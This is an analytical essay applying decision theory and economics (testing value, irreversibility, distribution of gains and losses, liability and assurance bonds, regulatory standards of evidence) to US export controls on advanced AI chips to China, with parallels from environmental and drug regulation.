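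Suppose that the American government can find out whether marginal compute matters only by selling chips. In the original example with p = 0.15, waiting is then worth 0 instead of 8.5, and loosening fully is worth 5. But the government could also license a share s of the chips as a pilot. Assume that the pilot reveals the truth after one period, that its licences run for both periods, and that its benefits and harm are proportional to its size. If the chips are harmless, the government gains 10s in the first period and 10 in the second, when it licenses the rest. If they are harmful, it licenses no more and is left with 20s − 100s. The expected value is

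0.85 × (10s + 10) + 0.15 × (20s − 100s) = 8.5 − 3.5s.

A pilot that uses a tenth of the chips is worth 8.15, almost as much as learning the truth without using any. The best pilot uses only as many chips as it takes to get an answer.

An action's testing value is the benefit it brings by producing information. It can justify some loosening even when the ordinary test favours the restriction. At p = 0.3, the same pilot has a direct expected value of 0.1 × (20 − 30) = −1. But it has a 70 percent chance of clearing the remaining nine-tenths of the chips, which are worth 9 in the second period. Its testing value is therefore 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, and its total value is 6.3 − 1 = 5.3. Although irreversibility favours waiting and testing value favours acting, both are reasons not to loosen everything at once.

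A pilot is much less attractive if small pilots seldom reveal anything. Suppose p is again 0.15 and the probability of an answer is the square root of the share of chips licensed, so that a pilot with a quarter of the chips has an even chance of producing one. The best pilot then licenses about 65 percent of the chips and is worth 5.65, only a little more than the 5 from loosening completely.

I expect a chip pilot to be closer to this second case. The chips would have to arrive first, and few of those approved by May 2026 had arrived by July. Even after delivery, officials would have nothing to compare the buyer's next model with. A pilot could answer narrower questions, such as whether buyers pass chips on to the military or order fewer from Chinese manufacturers, though a buyer who knows about the trial can behave well until it ends.

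### Testing first and deciding afterwards

In their preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out how a regulator should run such a test. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to some or all of the population in the first period, and the release can be reversed. The harm to everyone else is proportional to the number of users. A larger test is more likely to produce information, but with diminishing returns, so even a very small one may be worthwhile. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe the developer's beliefs.

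Under the best policy, the regulator allows full release at once if the system's expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Otherwise, it permits a test with a limited number of users, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal based on the results. Without regulation, developers would test on too many people, because they bear only part of the harm and underestimate it.

The limit on the test depends on the ratio of what the regulator expects to gain later from the information to what each additional test user costs now. For example, suppose a system is equally likely to bring a net benefit of 1 per user or a net harm of 4. The expected cost of a test user is then 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The expected gain from knowing the answer before the second period is 0.5 for each member of the population. Suppose also that the two periods count equally and the probability of an answer is the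 square root of the share of people in the test. The regulator chooses the share m that maximises

0.5√m − 1.5m.

The best share of the population to test is 1/36, or about 2.8 percent, which gives a one-in-six chance of an answer. If testing a tenth were enough to guarantee an answer, the regulator should test the full tenth.

Guerreiro and colleagues argue that taxes can't generally achieve the same result. A tax on the harm a system actually causes has too little effect on a developer who doesn't expect to cause harm. A tax adjusted for the developer's optimism would work if the regulator could observe that optimism, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Limits on the number of users avoid this problem because they don't depend on the developer's beliefs. However, the model measures welfare using the regulator's estimate of the risks, so a company that considers that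 estimate too pessimistic would not accept that the resulting limits are the best policy.

Guerreiro and colleagues report that Joshua Gans, in a 2024 paper, found that learning from adoption can justify spreading AI faster if adoption is reversible. In their own model, if release is irreversible, the two-stage policy reduces to the ordinary test of allowing the system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbidding it otherwise. But they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which also removes the decision about whether to extend the release to more people. In the invented pilot, nobody can recall the chips, but the pilot is still valuable because the government hasn't licensed the rest.

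The pilot example has a similar gap, because it assumes the government can hold back most of the chips for a period and lose only that period's benefits. If Chinese chipmakers used the time to win customers who never came back, some of the loss from waiting would be irreversible too.

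## Which choice is harder to undo?

In the two-period example, waiting was worth 8.5 and loosening now was worth 5. That comparison assumes that Chinese buyers who cannot get chips in the first period will still want them in the second. If half of them switch to Chinese suppliers and never return, the second-period benefit falls from 10 to 5. Waiting is then worth only 0.85 × 5 = 4.25, so the government should loosen now. Loosening now is the better choice whenever waiting would eliminate more than about 41 percent of the second-period benefit.

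A loss of customers counts against waiting only if waiting causes it. Suppose the same buyers would have switched by the second period anyway, perhaps because their government told them to. The second-period benefit is then 5 under either policy. Loosening now is worth 10 + 5 − 0.15 × 100 = 0, while waiting is still worth 4.25. So two people who agree that Nvidia will lose its Chinese customers can still disagree about whether to wait, because they may disagree about whether waiting causes the loss.

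Loosening a restriction and keeping it can both have effects that no later decision can undo. A government therefore has to compare the effects of both choices, because an irreversible effect of one isn't enough reason to make the other.

### Pollution that stays and money already spent

In the land example only development was irreversible, but with pollution both choices can be hard to undo. Emitted gas stays in the atmosphere for a long time, and a power company that installs equipment to prevent it cannot get its money back. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes why a government that expects better information may want to emit less today, to avoid pollution it can't remove, but may also want to invest less in pollution control, to avoid equipment that turns out to be useless. In Kolstad's models, faster learning means lower emissions now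 if the cost of control is fully recoverable. If some of that cost is unrecoverable, faster learning can either raise or lower current emissions.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, works out a case in which the unrecoverable cost of control wins. Pollution builds up and decays slowly, and the damage from each unit changes unpredictably over time. At any moment the government can pay a single unrecoverable cost and end emissions for good. Without uncertainty, and if the damage has no upward or downward trend, it should act as soon as the damage it would prevent equals that cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until the damage is larger by a factor of

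γ/(γ − 1), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

The discount rate is r, and σ is the annual volatility of the damage. If r is 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, γ is 2, so the damage must be twice the cost. If σ rises to 40 percent and r stays the same, the damage must be nearly four times the cost. Pindyck explains that acting commits society to the whole cost at once, while a short delay adds only a little more pollution. He concedes that treating every cost of a policy as unrecoverable may be extreme.

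Saphores and Carr's *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect* reaches the opposite conclusion when the amount of pollution is highly uncertain. In one of their examples, a government that could predict that amount exactly should wait until it reached 6 units before cutting emissions. If the amount fluctuated at random by about 15 percent a year, the government should cut at once, however little pollution there was. When uncertainty is small, either irreversibility can outweigh the other.

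The results differ because uncertainty affects the expected benefit of a cut in only one of the models. In Pindyck's, more uncertainty only makes waiting more valuable. Saphores and Carr assume that damage rises faster than the amount of pollution, and that the random swings grow with that amount. More uncertainty then also raises the expected damage that a cut would prevent, eventually by enough to outweigh the value of waiting.

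In the case of chips, the chips already in China and the AI models trained on them correspond to lingering pollution. Lost customers and the factories that Chinese companies build in response to the restriction correspond to pollution equipment. Uncertainty would strengthen the case for the restriction if each additional chip does more harm when China already has many. But the analogy is imperfect because the pollution models concern a new restriction, and the United States has restricted advanced chips since October 2022. Some of the irreversible losses have already occurred, and existing Chinese factories will not disappear if the restriction ends, so only the further losses from keeping it should count against it.

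### Lost options and losses that nothing can replace

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that if a company delays an oil project by five years, nobody will ever have that oil at the time it would have arrived. Irreversibility in this sense applies to every decision, so it can't help anyone choose.

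Sunstein distinguishes two narrower meanings of irreversibility. An irreversible step may remove an option that people would want once they know more, or it may destroy something that nothing can replace, such as a species of tiger. The first meaning supports paying a premium for flexibility, of the kind that quasi-option value measures. The second is a reason not to treat the tiger as interchangeable with a sum of money, but it doesn't determine how much to pay to protect it.

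Selling an H200 removes the government's option to withhold that chip. Lives lost in a war would be irreplaceable, and so might a free political system. Other sales can replace Nvidia's lost revenue, although American industry may not be able to win back a foreign customer who has rebuilt their software around another company's chips. These losses differ too much for an official to learn much by labeling them all "irreversible effects" and counting how many fall on each side.

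An irreversible effect must also be serious to deserve special treatment. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but rarely matters. He also notes that preventing one irreversible harm can cause another, so governments often have to consider more than one. For example, a country that burns less coal to slow climate change may build more nuclear power stations, which have lasting dangers of their own.

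### Four questions about undoing a step

Sunstein treats reversibility as a matter of cost, since people can restore even a lost forest if they spend enough. Reversibility also depends on how long recovery takes. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe a lake polluted by sewage, whose nutrients feed algae. After the town diverts the sewage, the algae remain plentiful for some time because the nutrients are now in the algae and the mud. The trout may take many years to recover. If another species has taken their place, they may never come back, even in clean water.

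Officials can judge how hard a step is to undo by asking who could reverse it, what that would take, how fast it could happen, and what would remain afterwards. The table applies these questions to keeping the restriction and to three ways of giving a rival access to advanced AI. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

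| Step | Who could reverse it? | At what cost? | How fast? | What would remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selling chips** | Washington can stop new sales, but only the holder can give up delivered chips | Later sales | At once for new sales, years for delivered chips to become outdated | The chips, the models trained on them and what developers learned |
| **Renting access to chips** | The data centre's owner, or a government with power over the owner | The owner's rental income | Days to months | Models and results the customer has already copied |
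| **Publishing model weights** | Nobody, once others have copies | No payment would be enough | Never, though the model becomes outdated | Every copy and every model built from one |
| **Keeping the restriction** | Washington | Little to change the rule, possibly a great deal to win back buyers | Days for the rule, years for the buyers, if they return | Chinese factories, and software written for Chinese chips |

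Even when a repair is possible, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is complete, as Sunstein notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018). For example, a company that promises to delete a set of weights may have kept a copy.

The answer to the last question can change the decision in the two-period example. Suppose that the government allows Chinese companies to rent chips instead of buying them, that the benefits are the same, and that half of the harm of 100 would occur in each period. If the chips prove harmful, the government ends the rentals after the first period. Allowing rentals now is worth

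0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (10 − 50) = 11,

compared with 8.5 for waiting and 5 for selling the chips. But if 80 percent of the harm would occur despite the cut-off, allowing rentals is worth only 6.5, and the government should wait. The dividing line is two-thirds. Being able to cut off a customer within a day is of little use if the customer has already trained the dangerous model.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

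The US government has tried to take back some rented access to chips. On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. The rule took effect four days later.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 by Nvidia's published specifications, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. That is less than 1 percent of the 100,000 or so chips in the largest American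 training runs that Harithas considered.

The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data centre starts using its chips to give Chinese companies access above the threshold, it needs permission (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that were already providing such access had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS decides case by case. Companies can claim an exclusion for computing used only for certain commercial recommender systems.

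The US government has no comparable way to set a deadline for H200s that a Chinese company owns and keeps in China, so the rule is good evidence that rented access is easier to withdraw, though it doesn't yet show that withdrawal works. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), existing data centres that fail to get a licence "face future export restrictions". That threat is strong if the owner needs more American chips, but weaker if it already has enough. The law firm also calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so owners may challenge them.

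Enforcement will also depend on information. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and a data centre's refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. This would be workable for running existing models but poor for training a frontier model, which needs chips that work together.

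The same rule formally abolished a control on exporting certain AI model weights. That control was part of a January 2025 framework that BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The government therefore tightened control over the kind of access it can most easily withdraw, while dropping a control on weights, which it could never get back once exported. The practical change may be small, since the companies that own valuable weights have their own reasons to guard them. But the rule suggests that reversibility did not determine which controls the government kept.

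### Would the restriction build a rival industry?

The main irreversible harm that critics attribute to chip controls is Chinese self-reliance. If Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which use the revenue to develop better chips. Programmers then write software for those chips, and American companies may have no market left when the controls end.

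ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law-and-economics think-tank in early 2025, sets out both sides. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that the controls encourage competition in an industry that the United States dominates. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, despite being under some of the strictest American controls. Few H200s reached China after Washington approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips. This also fits Thompson's argument, because permission to sell didn't restore the trade, but the conditions on the licences could explain that too.

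The timing of Chinese progress weakens the critics' argument. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was selling chips of the same generation as the phone's processor by July 2022, three months before the broad controls began. Those controls can't have caused this, though Huawei had been under American sanctions since 2019. China was evidently already trying to become self-reliant, so the comparison should include only the progress that the chip restriction causes.

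The controls on chipmaking machines also seem to have slowed the rival industry. Gregory Allen, an analyst whom ICLE cites, reported that the controls held SMIC's output of these chips to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned hundreds of thousands. Thompson would tighten the controls on machines, because they limit how many customers Chinese manufacturers can serve, and drop those on finished chips, because they give those manufacturers customers. His proposal answers the self-reliance argument, but it would supply Chinese developers with computing power in the meantime.

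Sellers may also lose less than they fear. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that makers of chipmaking equipment replaced their lost Chinese sales within a few quarters, and that two years under the controls were among the best in their history. But chip investment was booming at the time, and the finding is weak evidence about whether Chinese buyers would return.

How much China's self-reliance in chips matters depends on how soon AI becomes decisive, which is disputed. If the contest ends in three years, a Chinese chip industry that needs ten to catch up would be too late to affect it. The evidence in ICLE's brief is nearly two years old and could not settle how fast Chinese production would grow. Rhodium Group's projections from December 2026 still allowed for both slow and fast growth.

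A more serious irreversible cost concerns Taiwan, where TSMC makes the world's most advanced chips. China has less to lose from a war that would destroy TSMC's factories if it can't buy their chips or no longer needs them. ICLE warns that once China can make such chips itself, its dependence on Taiwan may be impossible to restore. A war would cause losses that are irreplaceable in Sunstein's sense, so the restriction could also contribute to a catastrophe. ICLE gives no probability for this, and a decision to go to war would depend on much besides chips. Still, anyone who multiplies a small probability of AI catastrophe by an enormous harm should make the same calculation for Taiwan.

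### When the restriction is the danger

Some restrictions could be harder to undo than anything they prevent. A blogger who reports having had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls makes this case against much stricter controls (thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*). If slowing AI down requires control over the world's supply of computing power, whoever runs that system will hold enormous power and may use it to stay in charge permanently. People who want to slow AI down often leave out this risk when they compare a large risk of extinction with a harmless delay.

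Defenders of such a system often compare chips to uranium, which governments already control. The blogger thedavidsj replies that uranium in bulk has essentially two uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses. After months of looking for a way to detect dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else, thedavidsj concluded that there probably isn't one.

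The answer to the first of the four questions is alarming here, because the people who could lift the restriction would be those who gain from it. But the argument weakens quickly as the controls become milder. Congress can repeal an export rule, and barring Chinese companies from renting American chips doesn't put them under a global authority. The blogger accepts some export controls and customer checks, and offers no evidence for the personal judgement that severe controls are probably more dangerous than the risks they address. The argument does show that the zero in the payoff table's "keep" row is only an assumption, and that it becomes a worse one as the restriction becomes more drastic.

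In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments hold off on heavy regulation of AI while building the ability to regulate competently later, so that they don't commit too early in either direction. They object to regulating early partly because rules tend to stick, so a government that chose badly would find it hard to change course. But they want governments to start building capacity now, because it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to test AI systems and share information.

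Their programme includes reporting by AI developers to the government, independent audits, whistleblower protections, testing of advanced models, and rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears. They also want agencies rather than legislatures to set technical thresholds. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run for a leading model. The 12 million TPP threshold is easier to correct than the 18-month ban in the AI Overwatch Act, because BIS can change the threshold without a new law, while ending the ban early would take another act of Congress.

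Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this capacity, since even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the money. Like other arguments that rely on enormous stakes, this one would justify nearly any programme with a small chance of working. A better argument is that the burden on companies can be small. Winter and Bullock say one abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

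They wrote about new regulation of AI developers, so their advice to hold back doesn't cover a chip restriction that already exists. The case for building capacity applies more easily. The November rule requires monthly reports on certain chip shipments to American-owned buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, including the quantity and final destination. These records would help officials enforce a restriction or loosen it selectively. But the records can't make a sale reversible, so a government that wants to be able to change its mind would have to build the capacity before the chips ship, and start with rentals.

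## Who pays for each error?

The payoff table adds up gains and losses without showing whose they are. Suppose the seller in the invented example receives 15 of the 20 units of benefit, while the public receives the other 5 and bears all 100 units of harm.

| | Expected gain from loosening | Gain at p = 0.15 | Favours loosening if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller** | 15 | 15 | always |
| **Public** | 5 − 100p | −10 | p is below 0.05 |
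| **Planner who adds up both** | 20 − 100p | 5 | p is below 0.2 |

People who agree that p is 0.15 can therefore still want different policies, because the planner's gain of 5 combines a gain of 15 for the seller with a loss of 10 for the public. Some arguments about p may really be about this split, since a seller has little reason to admit that it would want to sell no matter what p is.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump's green light for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire* (2026) quotes both sides of the public argument about chips. An Nvidia spokesperson spoke of "real jobs for real Americans", while Matt Pottinger, a former White House adviser on Asia, told Congress that the sales would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare and drones. The jobs and profits would go mostly to people connected with the chip industry, while a stronger Chinese military would endanger many people who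 aren't.

### Is a net gain enough?

The standard defence of the planner's view is the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. It counts a policy as an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. At p = 0.15, the seller could give the public 12, leaving the seller with 3 and the public with 2. Loosening passes the test even if the seller gives the public nothing, because Kaldor considered whether to compensate the losers a political question that economists had no special authority to answer.

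Hicks argued that applying the test to many decisions would probably make nearly everyone in a society better off in the long run. This is plausible for roads and reservoirs, where people who lose from one project may gain from the next. It is less plausible if the same few companies gain from every loosened export rule, or if one loss is too large for later gains to offset.

A stricter test would allow the sale only if the seller actually pays. But a payment for bearing a risk isn't the same as a payment for the harm. If the seller pays 12 in advance, a fair price for the risk, and the chips turn out to be harmful, the public ends up with 5 + 12 − 100 = −83.

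Calculating averages also cannot resolve the objection that some of the people at risk may receive none of the 5, and that nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but most also benefit from the roads. A person in Taiwan threatened by a better-equipped Chinese military gets no comparable benefit from Nvidia's sales.

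This objection is more useful as a reason to give extra weight to losses that fall on people who never agreed to the risk than as a veto, though it doesn't determine how much weight to add. As a veto, it would forbid almost everything, because nearly every activity puts a little risk on some bystander. It would also count against restrictions. A ban on a useful drug harms patients who never agreed to it, and if chip controls make a war over Taiwan more likely, as ICLE fears, the same person in Taiwan bears that risk too.

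### The 25 percent payment

The US government collects a payment on H200 sales. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe it as a 25 percent tariff on each shipment, paid to the Treasury. President Trump said the United States was "getting 25% of the chips, in terms of the dollar value".

Suppose the seller's profit of 15 in the example comes from revenue of 30. A payment of a quarter of the revenue, or 7.5, leaves the seller with a profit of 7.5 and raises the public's benefit from 5 to 12.5. The public should then favour the sale if p is below 0.125, compared with 0.05 without the payment. At p = 0.15, it still expects to lose 2.5.

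The seller might instead pass the whole tariff on to Chinese buyers. It would then keep its 15, and the total American benefit would be 27.5, which raises the planner's threshold to 0.275. The public would still have an expected loss of 2.5. A payment can therefore make a sale look much better for the country as a whole without quite compensating the people who bear the risk.

The Treasury at least represents the American public more than Nvidia's shareholders do. If sales reached $50 billion a year, Huang's estimate for the Chinese market, the Treasury's quarter would be $12.5 billion, or about $37 for each American. But the money goes into general revenue and isn't reserved for soldiers, for hospitals that hackers might attack or for people in other countries. There also can't have been much of it by July 2026, because few H200s had reached China. Esposito and Sergi add that the arrangement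 has no statutory basis, which makes it an unreliable way to compensate people for harm that may take years to appear.

The payment also gives sellers no reason to be careful, because they owe the same 25 percent whether or not they have checked their buyers. And the government now earns money from each sale it allows. An official who needs revenue this year benefits from a licence immediately, while a successor may have to deal with the harm.

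### The official's own costs

Officials receive praise or blame rather than the payoffs in the table, and they can usually expect more blame for a harm that people can see. Suppose a drug regulator would suffer 40 units of blame for approving a harmful drug and 1 for blocking a good one. With these numbers, the break-even formula gives the regulator a threshold of 1/(1 + 40), or about 0.024. If society's threshold is 0.2, the regulator will block many drugs that patients would be better off having.

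Patients who die waiting for an unapproved drug mostly don't know that it would have saved them, whereas those injured by an approved drug can be identified and have doctors and lawyers to help them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 law requiring American drug companies to prove that new drugs work. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Other things also changed after 1962, so the law may not have caused the whole decline.

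Later evidence suggests that the bias depends on who can make their losses visible. In the 1980s, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters and made the victims of delay as visible as the victims of a bad drug. In 2002, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with more press coverage and richer patient organisations. This is consistent with officials responding to pressure, although the diseases that attract coverage may also be the ones where speed matters most.

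The two errors also differ in how easy they are to discover. A commentary from FEE, an American free-market group, points out that researchers keep testing a drug after its approval, so they can discover a mistake, but few people keep testing a drug that the regulator has refused. That is a reasonable argument for leniency if doctors can stop prescribing the drug in time, but not if the main concern is the harm done before anyone discovers the mistake.

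For chips, the bias may instead favour loosening. Nvidia knows roughly how much it loses when officials refuse a licence, and says so. If a Chinese model later helps someone break into an American power grid, nobody will be able to show how much the H200s contributed. An official who expects 10 units of blame for a mistaken restriction and 5 for a mistaken loosening has a personal threshold of 10/15, or about 0.67. That official would loosen the restriction at p = 0.5, even though the expected result of loosening is 20 − 50 = −30. An official whose career depends on seeming tough on China would have the opposite bias.

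### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A company that could earn billions from a decision can afford to keep lobbyists in Washington. An expected loss of $50 billion, shared among 340 million Americans, is about $150 each. Few people would spend a week studying export rules to save $150, and each would benefit just as much if someone else did it.

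Esposito and Sergi describe a case that fits this pattern. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before exporting them. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final version after the White House opposed it. But the White House may have been acting on its own view of how to compete with China rather than responding to pressure from chipmakers.

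The restriction also has concentrated supporters. American companies that compete with Chinese AI developers gain if those developers lack chips, and American buyers gain if Nvidia has more to sell at home. The public sometimes has influence too, because politicians can win votes by opposing China even if voters know little about chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend export controls to rented chips. Since lobbying doesn't always favour loosening, officials should ask everyone who submits an estimate of p what they would gain from each decision.

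### Making the seller pay for harm

A government can make the seller bear other people's losses instead of asking officials to weigh them. If the seller had to pay for the whole harm, it would expect 15 − 100p from the sale and would refuse to sell once p exceeded 0.15. This is a little too cautious, because the seller ignores the public's gain of 5 and so would turn down sales with p between 0.15 and 0.2 that are worth making overall.

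A larger problem arises when the seller can't pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. The expected penalty is the probability of harm multiplied by the smaller of the harm and the assets.

If the chip seller can pay at most 40, its expected profit is 15 − 40p, so it will sell at any p below 0.375. At p = 0.3, it expects a profit of 3 from a sale that costs the country 10.

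The limit also gives the seller less reason to take care. Suppose that spending 3 on checking buyers would reduce p from 0.15 to 0.10. The checks would reduce the expected harm by 5, so they are worth making. But they would reduce the seller's own expected payment by only 0.05 × 40 = 2, so it won't make them.

Shavell shows that a negligence rule handles this better. Under this rule, the seller pays only if it failed to take proper care, so by spending 3 it avoids all liability, an expected payment of 0.15 × 40 = 6. But the rule doesn't stop a careful seller from making a sale that is too dangerous even with the checks.

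Compulsory insurance for the full 100 could solve both problems if the insurer can see whether the seller checks its buyers. The premium would be 15 without the checks and 10 with them, so the seller would save 5 on the premium by spending 3 on checks. If the insurer can't see this, the seller pays the same premium either way and has no reason to take any care. Sellers with limited assets won't buy full cover voluntarily, because part of the premium would pay for damage they would never have had to cover. In Shavell's example, that part is seven-tenths of the premium.

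A government can also require companies to hold enough assets before they may act. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected cost of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily have paid the expected cost. Shavell (2005) returns to both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and finds that either can keep out companies whose activities would be worthwhile.

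Nvidia could pay for a great deal of damage, though not for a war. For chips, liability would probably fail before Nvidia's ability to pay mattered, when a court asked whether the sale had caused the harm. Officials can't tell from the evidence what an H200 adds to a Chinese model, and neither could a judge. An insurer would have the same difficulty, because it has no record of similar losses from which to calculate a premium.

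### Money held in advance

An assurance bond avoids the problem of missing assets by collecting the money in advance. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) describes a scheme in which a company deposits a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause. The money earns interest in escrow. The company gets it back, with part of the interest, if it can prove that the damage hasn't happened and won't. Otherwise the money goes towards repairs and compensation.

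The environmental bond grew out of the deposit on a returnable bottle. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, adapts it to activities with no track record, where nobody can calculate an expected loss. To set the bond, the authority uses ordinary probabilities for the familiar parts of the activity and the worst loss that wouldn't greatly surprise it for the unfamiliar parts. The bond falls if research makes that loss less believable, so the company has a reason to pay for the research.

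In the chip example, let p be 0.1. With a bond of 100, the seller expects to forfeit 10 and gives up perhaps 8 in returns it could have earned elsewhere. These total 18, so it won't post the bond for a profit of 15. If research costing 2 would persuade officials that the harm could be no more than 50, the expected forfeit would fall to 5 and the lost returns to 4. The seller would then expect to gain 15 − 5 − 4 − 2 = 4, so the research is worth funding.

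However, the bond rewards a lower estimate, which isn't necessarily more accurate. A company that commissions five studies and submits only the most reassuring would also get a smaller bond. To prevent this, officials would need to choose the researchers themselves or see every study, including those with results unfavorable to the company.

Bonds have worked reasonably well where inspectors can check for damage, for example by testing the water beside a mine. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, reviewed American assurance rules and concluded that they considerably improve cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement, though governments could still improve the rules. A bond on chip sales would be harder to design, because no company could deposit enough to cover the cost of a war. A chip seller also could never prove that a foreign military's secret use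 of AI had caused no harm, since nobody can inspect that use, so the government would never return the bond and it would work as a tax.

A smaller bond could cover something officials can check. For example, a seller might forfeit a deposit if its chips turn up with a buyer the licence doesn't allow. The deposit would give the seller a reason to look into its customers, which the 25 percent payment doesn't. It wouldn't help if the approved customer were itself the danger.

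### Who should pay for the evidence?

Regulators usually know less about a product than the company that wants to sell it. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows how a regulator can make use of the company's knowledge. The regulator first commits to a standard of evidence. The company, which knows whether the product works, then decides whether to pay for a trial, and can't recover the cost if the trial fails.

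Suppose an application costs 10 and approval is worth 200. If the regulator approves 5 percent of products that don't work, an applicant with such a product expects to make 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0. At any lower rate, it expects to lose money, so it doesn't apply. An applicant whose product works and has an 80 percent chance of passing expects to make 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, so it applies. In general, the false-approval rate should not exceed the cost of applying divided by the value of approval.

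This standard doesn't depend on how likely the product is to work. In an earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), Tetenov notes that a regulator guarding against the worst case would normally have to refuse everything, since any test might pass a bad product. Once bad applicants choose to stay away, the same regulator can approve products. A regulator with a reliable estimate of the share of good products should be somewhat more lenient, letting in a few slightly bad products to give the good ones a better chance.

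*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) applies the rule to the final stage of drug trials. An average cost of $119.2 million and an average profit of $802 million give a rate of 14.9 percent. Tetenov had no profit figures for individual drugs, so the $802 million is average research spending, used as a substitute. The rate falls to 2.7 percent for the best-selling tenth of drugs, which have 5.5 times the sales, because the test has to be stricter when a company stands to gain more from approval.

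A test as lenient as the one Isakov and his co-authors recommended for pancreatic cancer may therefore attract worse drugs. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a $10 million trial that passes 5 percent of useless drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, companies with useless drugs stay away. If it is worth $1 billion, they apply, and with 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs are useless.

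They also calculated what a company would expect to earn by submitting a placebo under simplified versions of the FDA's rules, if the trials cost $50 million.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two successful trials** | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
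| **One trial with a strong result** | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| **One success in two trials** | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. Bates and colleagues leave out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which discourage cheating. They also assume that companies know whether their drugs work, which is seldom true.

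Tetenov's 2014 draft shows that the rule can still hold when the applicant is somewhat uncertain, but not always. In his counterexample, a product has a 90 percent chance of being harmful and a 10 percent chance of being both beneficial and extremely profitable. The applicant expects to gain from the trial, while the regulator expects to lose. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that the regulator's error rate depends on how willing companies are to take risks.

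Making applicants pay can also keep out good products. If an application costs 10 and approval is worth 12, a company whose product has an 80 percent chance of passing expects to lose 0.4 (0.8 × 12 − 10) and doesn't apply. This can happen with drugs for rare diseases, and the regulator has no record of it. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) count these missing products as errors in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* and let companies choose the size of their trials. In their model, the conventional 5 percent threshold suits the median revenue of drugs in three major categories.

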